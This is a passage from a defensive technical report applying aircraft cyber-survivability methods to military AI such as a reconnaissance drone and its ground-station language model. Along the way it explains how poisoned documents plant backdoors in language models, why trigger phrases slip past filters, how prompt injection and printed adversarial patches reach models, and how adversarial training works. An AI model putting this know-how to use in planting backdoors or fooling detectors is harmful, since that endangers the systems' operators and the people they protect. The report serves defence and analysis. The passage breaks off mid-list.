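This split is not in the aircraft literature, but Barnett draws a similar distinction. He separates a cyber effect from the system effect it causes, such as the loss of some capability, and both of these from the impact on the mission. He wants engineers to focus on the system effect, with the methods they already use for any other failure or damage, and to worry less about the cyber effect on its own.

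In the invented drone example, P(E|H) was 0.5 and P(K|E) was 0.6, which gives a P(K|H) of 0.3. Another drone could reach the same 0.3 with a model that nearly always fails (P(E|H) = 0.9) and operators who catch two errors in three (P(K|E) = 0.33). The two drones are equally vulnerable, but the second has far more to gain from a better model and would become much more vulnerable if its operators were tired or busy.

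The short formula leaves out kills without a model error, as when a suspicious operator turns the drone back. The full formula has a second term for them:

P(K|H) = P(E|H) × P(K|E) + P(no E|H) × P(K|H and no E)

If the operator turns back on one in ten of the missions where the model withstood the hit, P(K|H) rises from 0.30 to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The short formula, which omits the second term, is good enough when such cases are rare. They may become more common if commanders train operators to be suspicious, since suspicion lowers P(K|E) but raises the second term.

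### Estimates that do not belong together

The chain rule is exact only if each factor describes the same missions, the same enemy and the same conditions as the factors before it. In practice, different teams will estimate the factors. Intelligence staff might estimate how often the enemy uses patches, a laboratory might measure how often patches fool the model, and an exercise might show how often operators notice the error. Multiplying the three results can give a wrong answer even if each is correct for the conditions its team studied.

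Suppose half of the drone's missions take place in clear weather and half in haze. In clear weather the camera picks up patches easily, so P(H) is 0.8, but the operator can check the video, so P(K|H) is only 0.2. In haze P(H) falls to 0.4 and P(K|H) rises to 0.5. The drone loses 16 percent of its missions in clear weather and 20 percent in haze, or 18 percent overall. An analyst who averages each factor separately multiplies 0.6 by 0.35 and gets 21 percent. The right overall value for P(K|H) is 0.3, not 0.35, because most hits happen in clear weather, where a hit is less likely to end the mission. The simplest way to avoid this error is to multiply the probabilities for each kind of weather first and then average the results.

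Unnoticed hits cause a larger error. If the operators in the invented case recorded all 18 kills in 100 missions but noticed only 12 of the 42 harmless hits, their records would contain 30 hits, giving a P(H) of 0.3 and a P(K|H) of 0.6. Both figures are wrong, but their product is still 0.18 because the errors cancel. If a laboratory then measured P(K|H) correctly as 0.3, and an analyst multiplied it by the recorded P(H) of 0.3, the product would be 0.09, half of the true rate.

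Some kills may also go unnoticed. Bryant asks how a pilot would know that a cyber attack had happened, given that aircraft systems often fail without one. A drone operator would find it even harder to tell, because the system gives no fault message when it misses a column of tanks. If the army blames 6 of the 18 kills on bad luck or a poor model, it will record a P(K) of 0.12 instead of 0.18, and multiplying the probabilities correctly will not fix the undercount.

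### One model in a hundred drones

P(K) applies to one system on one mission. Suppose 100 drones fly one mission each and P(K) is 0.16 for every drone. If the drones' outcomes are independent, the commander should expect about 16 kills, with a standard deviation of about 3.7 (the square root of 100 × 0.16 × 0.84). More than 30 kills would be very rare.

At the other extreme, all 100 drones carry the same flawed model, and the enemy's attack works either on all of them or on none. There is an 84 percent chance of no kills and a 16 percent chance of 100 kills. The average is still 16 kills, but that result never happens. A commander who keeps 20 drones in reserve is well prepared for the first situation. In the second, the commander either doesn't need the reserve or loses the battle despite having it.

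A backdoor creates a risk that is partly shared across the fleet and partly separate for each drone. The first four steps happen once for the whole fleet, because every drone receives the same model. With Bryant's means, used only as an illustration, the chance that the model contains the backdoor is 0.791 × 0.644 × 0.649 × 0.663, or 0.22. If it does, each drone has a separate 0.819 × 0.90, or 0.74, chance of meeting the trigger and suffering a kill. A fleet of 100 drones therefore has a 78 percent chance of no kills from the backdoor and a 22 percent chance of losing around 74 drones or their missions.

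The same pattern appears over repeated missions. If P(K) is 0.16 and the missions are independent, a drone has about a 17 percent chance of flying ten missions without a kill. If a backdoor is the only threat, the chance is 78 percent, although P(K) on any single mission is the same. Ten missions without a kill would then be strong evidence that the model has no backdoor, if the enemy shows the trigger whenever it can. But an enemy that knows it has a backdoor in every drone has good reason to save the trigger for an offensive, so those ten missions may be very weak evidence.

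Aircraft designers already know this problem on a smaller scale. Bryant warns that several copies of the same component do not provide redundancy against a cyber attack, because one attack could disable them all. He would ideally use different hardware and software for each copy, but expects this to cost too much in most cases. Giving a fleet several different models would probably cost too much as well. One advantage of sharing a model is that developers can repair every drone with a single corrected version, if they find out what went wrong in time. Bryant notes that a missile can still kill after defenders learn about it, but they can fairly easily make a known cyber weapon harmless.

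### An enemy that responds to the defence

In the intrusion detection example, the experts changed one number and assumed that the enemy would not change its behaviour. An enemy that learned about the detector would look for a route that avoids it, or would disguise its traffic. If this raised the probability of implantation from 0.30 back to 0.50, P(K) would be 12 percent. The detector would still be useful, but it would provide less than half of the predicted improvement. A better question for the experts is how likely implantation is if the enemy knows about the detector and has had six months to plan around it. Enemies adapt to armour and jammers too, but they can usually produce new software faster than a new missile.

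Attackers also choose which weapons to use, and this affects the later factors in the chain. Suppose a laboratory tests many different patches on the drone's model and finds that half of them cause an error. An enemy with a stolen copy of the model can run the same test and lay only patches that work 80 percent of the time. P(E|H) is then 0.8 for the patches the drone encounters, and P(K) is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.29 instead of 0.18. The laboratory's figure is correct for the average patch, but P(K) depends on the patches the enemy uses.

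### Guessed numbers and Bryant's reply

Most of the probabilities in the chain are guesses, which is the most obvious objection to using it. A Pentagon presentation, DoD (2022), calls people "slow, expensive, and inconsistent" at analysing cyber attacks. Bryant says that the probabilities for missiles are hard to obtain and that those for cyber attacks are much harder. Adams and colleagues warn that a wrong estimate for one step could seriously damage the analysis, and suggest varying each estimate to see how much the result depends on it.

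Bryant replies that the chain is "a tool for determining the best mitigations, not a prediction". The arithmetic partly supports him. Intrusion detection lowered one factor from 0.663 to 0.300, which multiplied P(K) by about 0.45 regardless of the other five factors. If the enemy had an active weapon only 8 percent of the time, rather than the 79 percent the experts estimated, P(K) would fall from 1.6 to 0.7 percent instead of from 16 to 7, and the detector would still cut it by more than half.

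But a programme manager needs the absolute figures to decide whether the detector is worth its price. It prevents about nine kills per 100 missions on the experts' numbers, and about one on the lower numbers. The manager may also have to choose between the detector and protection against missiles, which requires a realistic P(K) for each threat. The ratio itself is no more reliable than the experts' two guesses about implantation. The reply therefore works for comparing two defences that act on the same step, but much less well for deciding how much to spend on either.

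The tutorial recommends putting P(K) into simulations of whole campaigns to show decision-makers how cyber weapons would affect their missions. DSIAC's introductory course also moves from single aircraft to missions and campaigns. To serve this purpose, P(K) probably has to be some kind of prediction, and Bryant accepts this more openly in later work.

### Scoring small steps

The later work replaces one large judgement with several small ones. Bryant (2024), in *Modeling Cyber Survivability*, tells analysts to break an attack into small steps, use data for each where they can, and let a computer combine the results. The motive is partly legal, since a law for fiscal year 2022 requires survivability testing across all types of threat. MTSI's *Using M&S to Determine Cyber Survivability* (2025), a notice from Bryant's employer about one of his articles, describes simulation as the "universal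 integrator" between these types. A simulation can use a P(K) for a missile and for a piece of malicious code, even though the two have little in common.

Bryant demonstrates the method on an imaginary armed drone, the MQ-99 Berserker. The enemy first plants malicious code through the supply chain, then triggers it with a radio signal. The 90 percent range for the probability of success is 30 to 70 percent for the first step and 65 to 85 percent for the second. The probability that both succeed has a mean of 37.4 percent and a range of 21.9 to 53.1 percent. Bryant then adds the attack to a combat simulation in which two Berserkers bomb targets inside a defended area. The cyber attack reduced the average number of targets struck from 4.4 to 2.5 out of 5 and increased drone losses from 10 to 42 over 50 runs.

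The two attacking drones made 100 flights in 50 runs, so the attack raised losses by 32 drones per 100 flights. Bryant calls this kind of figure the expected mission loss. Most of the result was settled before the simulation started. If every successful cyber attack destroyed a drone, and the remaining drones suffered the ordinary 10 percent losses, the side would lose about 44 drones per 100 flights. The simulation gave 42, so P(K|H) must have been close to 1, and the losses depend mainly on the two guesses. The first guess, 30 to 70 percent, is so wide that it gives little information.

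Bryant's simulation determined separately in each run whether the attack had succeeded, which suits a question about one mission. In a simulation of a whole campaign, this would spread the effects of a supply-chain attack too evenly across missions, because a factory either has or has not delivered compromised code to the entire fleet. A campaign simulation should determine once whether the fleet is compromised, and then determine for each mission whether the enemy sends the signal.

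*Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) gives the fullest guidance on estimating the probabilities. An attack tree is a diagram that starts from a loss and works back through the actions that could cause it. The analyst assigns a probability to each basic action and combines them, multiplying where the attacker must succeed at several actions. Where any one of several actions would be enough, the analyst uses a different rule, which assumes that the actions are independent. Bryant prefers to estimate the probabilities from data, then from models, and only then from direct expert judgement.

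His example of data is a study that found 83 confirmed cases of defence insiders taking information out between 1985 and 2017, which is roughly one person in a million. Assuming that nine out of ten were never caught, he raises this to one in 100,000. With 200 operators, the chance that at least one is working for the enemy is then about 0.002. An analyst could apply the same method to the people who label the drone's training photographs, although labelling contractors may differ a lot from defence staff with security clearances.

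For steps without data, Bryant builds a simple model from a survey. Cyber testers estimated the probability that an attack would succeed for every combination of five attacker goals, three levels of protection and three levels of engineering quality. This took 45 questions, where an earlier version would have needed 720. A regression then turned their answers into a formula that analysts can reuse for other components. In his example, the formula gave a probability of 0.30. Bryant cites research showing that such formulas predict better than the experts who supplied the answers, probably because a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

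He asks experts for a number directly only when neither data nor a model is available. One example is a 7 percent chance that an attacker takes over the drone's ground station through a classified network. Untrained people give ranges that are much too narrow. He reports that about 85 percent of people can be trained to give 90 percent ranges that contain the right answer about 90 percent of the time. However, they train on questions with known answers, and the skill may not carry over to predicting what a foreign intelligence service will do next year.

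Dividing an attack into many small steps can make the estimated chance of success too low. Experts who are unsure tend to choose a comfortable number such as 0.9 for any step that seems likely. At 0.9 per step, an attack divided into six steps has a 53 percent chance of success, and the same attack divided into twelve has a 28 percent chance. The attack hasn't become any harder, so the experts should have given the smaller steps higher numbers, but they may not realise this. A sensible check is to have a second group score the attack in fewer steps and see whether the totals agree.

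In this article, Bryant also starts P(H) from a different point. He assumes that the enemy has already decided to attack in a particular way, and leaves the probability of that decision to intelligence experts. In the tutorial's example, if the attack has already been launched, only the last two steps to a hit remain, so P(H) is 0.663 × 0.819, or 0.54, instead of 0.18. Comparing P(H) values from the two works without adjusting for this difference would give an error of a factor of three in this example.

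Tests can contradict a numerical estimate, but not a rating of "moderate" risk. If experts give each of 50 attacks a 7 percent chance of success and testers succeed with 20 of them, the experts have clearly misjudged something. Bryant proposes routinely comparing estimates with test results, though he lists trials on real, complex systems as future work. For the drone, P(E|H) is the easiest factor to check, since testers can run the model on thousands of pictures with patches in them, within the usual statistical limits of tests. Checking P(K|E) requires exercises with real operators, which are slower and more expensive. The first three steps of the chain depend on what the enemy has, knows and wants, so testers can do little to check them before a war.

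## Susceptibility: how attacks reach a model and how to keep them out

An attack path is a route by which a malicious mechanism can reach the model. Military AI systems have attack paths at every stage of development and use, from the collection of training data to the messages they receive in service. Defenders can restrict the early paths considerably, because they decide what goes into the training set and who may change the weights. They have much less control over what a camera records in the field, because the enemy decides what to put in front of it.

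### Collected data and labels

To poison training data, an attacker has to either place material where the developers will collect it or influence the people who label it. Neither requires access to a military network. An enemy targeting the reconnaissance drone could post altered aerial photographs on a public site or bribe a labelling contractor. It could also park oddly painted trucks under a known flight path, since the developers use the drone's footage in the next round of training.

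The best evidence on how much poisoned material an attack needs comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the clean training text to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100.

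Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make large models very hard to poison. In this experiment, the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

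The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so the experiment tested whether a model learns a backdoor but not whether an attacker can get the documents collected. On collection, they cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. In the chain of probabilities, the result applies only to the second half of implantation, after the material has passed screening. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is also probably easier than teaching it to ignore one type of truck, and the number of photographs needed to backdoor a vehicle detector could be higher or lower than 250.

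If the number of poisoned items matters more than their share, spot checks on a very large collection are nearly useless. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic filter does better, but if it catches nine poisoned documents in ten, the attacker can still get 250 through by submitting 2,500. A small collection is much easier to protect. If 250 of the drone's 20,000 training photographs were poisoned, someone who checked 200 at random would have a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one, though they would still have to recognise it.

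The main defence is provenance, a record of where each item came from and who has handled it. For each photograph, developers can record who took it, which camera they used and who labelled it. They can also store a hash, a short number computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. They can then reject photographs from unknown sources, and if a contractor later proves dishonest, they can remove that contractor's labels and retrain. If two people label each photograph independently, an attacker has to bribe both. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender also has a timing advantage, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can inspect the data and the finished model afterwards.

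Provenance records do not help against the oddly painted trucks, because the army's own drone took the pictures, an honest person labelled them, and the records are correct. The developers could leave out footage from areas the enemy controls, but that footage best shows what the enemy's vehicles currently look like.

### Pretrained models and suppliers

Developers who start from a published model inherit whatever its makers put into it, on purpose or by accident. An attacker can publish a model that developers are likely to choose, recruit someone at a supplier, or poison the data the supplier collects, which requires no contact with the supplier. The drone's ground station probably runs a language model that a company trained partly on text from the public web, so the 250-document result matters more for the ground station than for the vehicle detector.

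The customer can choose suppliers carefully, ask for records of the training data, and check the downloaded file's hash to make sure nobody swapped it in transit. An army could also train its own vehicle detector from scratch if it had enough pictures, but few armies could afford to train their own large language model.

Evidence is mixed on whether developers can remove a backdoor by training a model further. When Souly and colleagues continued to train a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Backdoors faded at different rates across the three ways of mixing in the poison that they compared, though all three had worked almost perfectly at first. They did not test whether a backdoor survives the full training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Developers therefore cannot yet rely on a given amount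 of further training to make a supplier's model safe.

### Updates

Tampering with an update requires more access than the other attacks. The attacker has to get into the repository, the maintenance laptop or the radio link, or steal the key that the developers use to approve new versions. Public experiments with tampered updates to military models are hard to find, but the problem is similar to those in ordinary software security, so defenders can use the same tools.

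Bryant's tutorial on aircraft lists three of these tools: code signing, whitelisting (letting only approved software run) and attestation (checking that the software and hardware have not changed). To sign a model, the developers hash its weights file and encode the hash with a private key that only they have. The drone checks the signature with the matching public key and refuses to load the file if even one weight is different. Whitelisting would stop the drone from running an unapproved model, and attestation would detect changes to the weights after loading.

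Bryant warns that attestation "[v]erifies the system hasn't changed, not that it is good." The same is true of signatures. If a model learned a backdoor from poisoned photographs and its developers don't know, they will still give it a valid signature. Signing therefore protects a model only after it is signed, and developers have to rely on provenance for everything before that.

Bryant also recommends a physical switch that someone must operate before an aircraft accepts new software. He prefers a switch with its own wiring, because an attacker can fake a message on the aircraft's data bus. He lists the switch among the ways of withstanding an attack, since it limits what malicious code can do once it is running. For an AI system, the switch belongs under susceptibility because it keeps altered weights out of the model.

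These checks can conflict with the need to change models quickly. A signature check takes almost no time, but testing and approving a new version can take weeks. During those weeks the drone flies with a model that the enemy may already know how to fool. A sensible rule would allow shorter testing in an emergency but always require the signature check.

### Sensors in the field

An attacker can put something in front of the drone's camera without any access to the drone. A network connection can reject data from unknown senders, but a camera has no way to authenticate what it sees. Covering the camera would reduce P(H) for this path to zero, but the drone needs light from places the enemy controls to find vehicles.

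In 2022, RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied how often an enemy could get a working pattern into view in practice. In the study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues' *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, the American side, Blue, searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio signals. People have time to go through only a small part of the data, so AI searches it and people review what it finds. The enemy, Red, tries to keep the asset from being found. The study assumes that Red cannot get into Blue's networks, and it leaves out decoys.

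For the camera test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property of high desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the three target detectors. Digitally inserted patches reduced detection almost to zero, but the printed ones worked much less well. At about 100 feet (30 metres), the printed patches made the detectors see the Jeep as two objects. Above that height they stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers concluded that hiding from long-range surveillance would take patches at least the size of football fields.

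In simulated radar tests, foot-wide metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a standard detection score from 57 to 32 percent. After the model was retrained on examples with reflectors, it scored 56 percent. The researchers thought reflectors were a poor choice for Red even without retraining, because a bright spot on a radar image attracts attention.

The study calculated that even if a patch fooled the detector in 99 percent of frames, Blue would still see the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second. But this assumes, as the study notes, that errors in different frames are unrelated. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the same patch from nearly the same angle, so the errors probably come in long runs, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds.

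RAND's main conclusion was that attacks designed to hide objects were less of a risk to the Pentagon than academic research implied, partly because Red often had cheaper and more effective methods that did not target AI. But camouflage nets also count as hits, even when an enemy chooses them only because they are cheaper than patches. The study therefore gives reasons to worry less about one kind of hit, but provides little evidence about P(H) as a whole.

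### What later physical tests changed

Other flights suggest that 100 feet is not a firm limit. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports tests with printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs. A camera filmed the cars from about 40 metres up, and a drone filmed them from about 60 metres. The tests covered sun and shade, and parked and moving cars. The patches cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 75 percent of its usual level. The attacker again had full knowledge of the detector, an older design called YOLOv3. The table of physical results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the flights may be no more recent than RAND's.

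Lower confidence causes the drone to miss a vehicle only if the score falls below the detector's cutoff. If the detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and discards anything below 0.5, a drop to 25 percent of normal leaves about 0.23 and the drone misses the car, while a drop to 75 percent leaves about 0.68 and the drone still reports it.

Woo and Lee also compared roof patches with strips laid on the ground around a car. In digital tests the strips worked best, cutting confidence by 86 percent on average. In physical tests they were generally less effective than the roof patches, so a defender who relied on the digital results would have prepared for the weaker attack. The strips probably did worse because small errors in placement and changes of viewpoint spoiled the arrangement.

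*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tests the effect of distance more carefully, though mostly in simulation. It restricts the patches to colours that a particular printer could produce and to a size that fits on a vehicle. At a resolution of 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a decal two metres wide covers only about 36 pixels, so the camera averages away most of its fine detail. The table gives results for one segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image as vehicle or background. The attacker knew this model, and the results by height use only frames taken from nearly overhead.

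| Simulated height | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 69% |
| 30 to 40 m | 18% |
| 40 to 50 m | 7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 4% |

The attack's success also depended on the camera angle. Across all heights, the attack succeeded in 29 percent of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of straight overhead, and never when it was more than 60 degrees from overhead.

The researchers then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed them with and without it under three lighting conditions. They scaled the distances to represent heights of 12 to 49 metres. The decal never fooled the detector in the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, but it did once at a closer distance. If the true success rate were 13.3 percent, 21 failures in a row would happen 5 percent of the time, so the test cannot rule out their reported simulated rate of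 12.1 percent. They estimate that a conclusive test would need around 100 pairs, and they warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

Another reason for caution about the 21 failures is that the physical test used a detector that draws boxes around vehicles, and in simulation the decals had hardly affected detectors of that kind. Optimised decals raised their failure rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over ordinary decals of the same size. Between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against these detectors came from simply having an object on the roof. Woo and Lee compared patched cars with bare ones in their physical tests, so part of the effect they report may also come from covering the roof, which an enemy could do with a tarpaulin.

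Drones that follow people or vehicles at close range are easier targets. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested umbrellas with an adversarial pattern, ordered from an online printing service, against drones that track a target by camera. Such drones typically work at up to about 20 metres. The pattern makes the tracker's box around the target shrink, as if the target were moving away, so the drone flies closer. As it approaches, the camera sees the pattern in more detail and the effect grows. Distance protected the high-flying drone in RAND's test, but it gives a tracking drone little protection because the attack draws the drone in.

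Attackers can also target the camera through its mounting. *Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb the mounting that steadies a drone's camera, making the drone switch to a different target. The attack worked 60 percent of the time against the built-in tracker of an industrial-grade drone in flight, although the attackers knew nothing about the tracker's internal design. The failures apparently came from the difficulty of controlling the sound outdoors, not from any resistance in the drone. Vibration-damping material might help and, unlike a lens cap, would let the camera keep working.

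RAND's caution still seems right for printed patches against high-altitude surveillance, but it is out of date for small drones that fly within tens of metres of their targets.

### Keeping a pattern out of the model

The defender can make it harder for a pattern on a truck to reach the model intact. RAND advised Blue to invest in a model that recognises vehicles at the smallest possible scale, so that an enemy would need very large patches. The drone could then fly higher, or its software could shrink each frame further, until the pattern disappears. But fine detail also helps to distinguish a tank from a truck, so the model loses some accuracy.

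Another option is input screening, which reduces susceptibility by using software to find suspicious patterns and blank them out before the frame reaches the model. If the software only warns the operator and the model still processes the frame, the attack has reached the model, and the warning helps the system withstand it. Shrestha and colleagues did not test screening, but they suspect that their decals would be harder to detect than the patches developers usually use to test such software, because printing and distance have already removed the sharp detail that some of it looks for.

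Screening also produces false alarms. If the software wrongly flags one clean frame in a thousand, it will raise 108 false alarms in an hour of video at 30 frames a second. Developers can require several suspicious frames in a row before the software raises an alarm, but an enemy might then use patterns that appear only briefly. Blanking out everything unfamiliar would be worse, because it would also hide new types of enemy vehicle.

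When a drone sends its video to a model on the ground, the defender can almost completely prevent attacks that alter the video on the way. An attacker who could alter it would no longer need one printed pattern that works from every angle. In a test by Shrestha and colleagues on 24 simulated frames, a single pattern made for all vehicles, without printing limits, hid 6.5 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered, while patterns made separately for each frame hid 47 percent. Authenticating the video link lets the ground station reject altered frames, which leaves the enemy with only the much weaker printed attack.

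### Text, files and recordings

An attacker can reach the language model in the ground station just by getting text into its input. The text could be a radio message, a captured document or a social media post, and it could contain a prompt injection or the trigger for a backdoor. Researchers have shown many times that prompt injection works on commercial systems, but there is little public evidence on military ones.

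The defender can accept messages only from authenticated senders, remove hidden text from files, and mark which words are instructions and which are material to summarise. Authentication works well for messages between friendly units, unless the enemy has captured a radio. It doesn't help with intelligence from enemy sources, such as captured documents, which an army reads because the enemy wrote them. Marking the instructions makes the model less likely to follow any that the enemy has put in a document, but the document still reaches the model, so this measure reduces vulnerability rather than susceptibility.

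Filters are also weak against backdoor triggers. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the models generally behaved normally when given a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the exact phrase has little to search for, and testing similar phrases usually won't reveal it.

Attackers can also use speech if the ground station transcribes intercepted radio calls. RAND's team altered a recording of the words "we plan on retreating" so that software transcribed it as "continue forward", while people heard no difference. The attack needed full knowledge of the transcription model. When the team sent recordings over a real radio, static prevented the software from transcribing either the altered or the unaltered ones.

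Cruder methods worked better than the sophisticated attack when RAND's team tested speaker-identification software on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. The software was right 82 percent of the time on clean recordings and 70 percent under the sophisticated attack. Added static lowered its accuracy to 56 percent, and a slightly lower sampling rate, which a listener would not notice, lowered it to 32 percent. The team suggested converting all recordings to the same low rate before they reach the model, which would remove the difference that the sampling-rate attack exploits. They also noted newer attacks that worked when played through a loudspeaker, without knowledge of the model, though mostly in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

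### Why secrecy about the model helps only a little

An attack designed on a stand-in model can also fool the original, as Bastian's face-recognition example showed. Researchers call this transfer. To measure how much less effective attacks are when the attacker relies on a stand-in, RAND's team trained a small image classifier that was right 73 percent of the time, then attacked it with different amounts of inside knowledge.

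| What the attacker knows | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Keeping everything secret raised the classifier's accuracy under attack from 8 to 18 percent, which is still too low to be useful. When the team blurred the attacker's training pictures to represent an enemy with different cameras, accuracy rose only to 20 percent.

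These results probably exaggerate how well attacks transfer in the field. The classifier was small, its pictures were 32 by 32 pixels, and the attacker could change every pixel. The team suspected that the pictures were so alike that an attacker could easily train a near copy of the classifier. Shrestha and colleagues found weaker transfer with simulated roof decals. On one segmentation model, a decal designed for that model raised the failure rate 15 percentage points above the rate with a plain decal, and one designed for a related model raised it 6 points. On the related model, its own decal raised the rate 5.6 points and the other decal raised it 3.2. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that a printed attack loses around half its strength when it transfers, so secrecy may protect better against printed patterns than RAND's table implies.

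RAND's team also tried keeping spare models to replace one that the enemy had stolen. They divided the training data among three models, which left each one weaker. Against an attacker with no inside knowledge, these models were right only 10 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels of each picture in a secret way worked better against attacks but reduced the model's accuracy on clean pictures by 20 percent.

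Since secrecy about the model mainly lowers vulnerability, an army that wants fewer attacks to reach its models should hide other facts, such as where its drones will fly and where its developers get their photographs. An enemy that doesn't know the search area has to put patches on many more trucks.

### Bryant's six concepts applied to AI

Bryant lists six concepts for avoiding a cyber attack, most of which he adapted from defences against missiles. The AI measures in the table are adapted from those concepts.

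| Bryant's concept | A measure for an AI system | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Record inputs and confidence scores, and search the footage for patterns after each mission | A patch that hides a truck leaves the operator with nothing odd to report |
| Signature management | Hide search areas, data sources and the names of labelling contractors | The enemy can often see or hear the drone coming |
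| Deception | Let the enemy find a decoy model or a false data source | An attack designed on the decoy may transfer to the real model |
| Cybersecurity hardening | Sign the weights, approve data sources and authenticate messages | A camera has no equivalent of a password |
| Threat suppression | Have a website remove poisoned material, or capture the enemy's stock of patches | Patches and web pages are cheap to replace |
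| Training and tactics | Teach labellers and maintainers how attacks arrive, and vary the drone's routes and heights | Routes that avoid patches may also give worse pictures |

Hardening carries over best, since a model's weights are files and defenders already know how to protect files. Signature management is harder to apply. Bryant recommends strengthening a weapon system's air gap (its lack of any connection to outside networks) and having testers check whether the gap really exists. Developers can disconnect their training computers too, but they still need photographs from outside, and a poisoned photograph is just as harmful when it arrives on a disk.

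Deception may be more promising than it appears in the table, because attackers find it hard to tell whether an attack has worked. Bryant makes this point about cyber weapons, and adds that an enemy fooled once will begin to doubt everything else it believes. If an operator recognises a patch, the drone could continue on its route as though it had detected nothing. The enemy would then keep using a pattern that operators can spot, and might even draw attention to its most valuable trucks by putting patches on them.

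Bryant considers threat suppression a niche measure, because an attacker needs very little equipment and can hijack someone else's. His argument is even stronger for an enemy who can make printed patches with a large-format printer. He suggests that sharing intelligence about the enemy with defenders may be more useful than disrupting the enemy's operations, though he doubts that anyone will share it. Soldiers who capture a patch should send it to the AI's developers, who can train the next model to ignore it.

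He thinks training is cheap and could be very valuable, but yearly computer security courses are not enough. He wants short, focused teaching from people whom the crews respect, and he wants ordinary exercises to include cyber attacks. The people who plan the drone's routes should get this training too. The simulated decals failed at steep angles, so a planner who expects roof patches could have the drone look from the side. The enemy can respond by putting patches on the sides of its trucks, and a detector trained mainly on overhead pictures will probably miss more vehicles from the side even if they have no patches.

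## Vulnerability of the model: when a hit produces a wrong output

The model may still give a correct output after a hit. The probability of a wrong output after a hit, P(E|H), depends on how the developers trained the model and how far the attacker can alter its input. Researchers have measured this probability far more often than the others in the chain, but mostly on everyday photographs and seldom on military imagery.

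### Robust accuracy and the perturbation limit

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter every picture within a fixed perturbation limit. A common limit is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change most people would hardly notice.

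The attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so robust accuracy is never higher than clean accuracy. The gap between them is the share of pictures on which the attack causes an error, so it is a fair estimate of P(E|H) for a single picture. A model with 90 percent clean accuracy and 50 percent robust accuracy has a P(E|H) of about 0.4.

An invented example shows how a model with high clean accuracy can have low robust accuracy. The model tells trucks from buses in pictures of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It adds up the brightness of half the pixels, subtracts the brightness of the other half, and answers "truck" if the result is positive. Every truck in the test set scores about +50 and every bus about −50, so clean accuracy is 100 percent. An attacker who knows the model then darkens each added pixel by 0.01 and brightens each subtracted pixel by 0.01. Nobody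 would see the difference, but the changes lower a truck's score by 100, from +50 to −50. The opposite changes make the model mistake buses for trucks, so robust accuracy against changes of up to 0.01 per pixel is zero. A tester who added random noise would miss the problem, because random changes of 0.01 mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 1.

Real networks are more complicated but can fail just as badly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a simple attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained to read handwritten digits from 99.2 to 6.4 percent. In *PRBench* (2025), some networks with ordinary training got 66 to 79 percent of clean inputs right but almost none under attack.

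A buyer who compares models only by their accuracy on unaltered inputs may also choose the one that loses more accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compares two models that answer questions about pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered pictures, but its accuracy fell less under attack, especially when the attacker could make larger changes to the pictures.

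### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on pictures that the developers have altered to cause errors. Mądry and colleagues expressed it as a worst-case optimisation:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's weights. S is the set of changes within the perturbation limit, and δ is one of them. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label, and E is the average over the training pictures. The "max" finds the most damaging allowed change to each picture, and the "min" finds the weights that do best against those changes. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the "max". In practice the developers repeat four steps:

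1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. For each picture, search for the allowed change that raises the loss most. Mądry and colleagues used seven small steps for photographs.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the correct labels.
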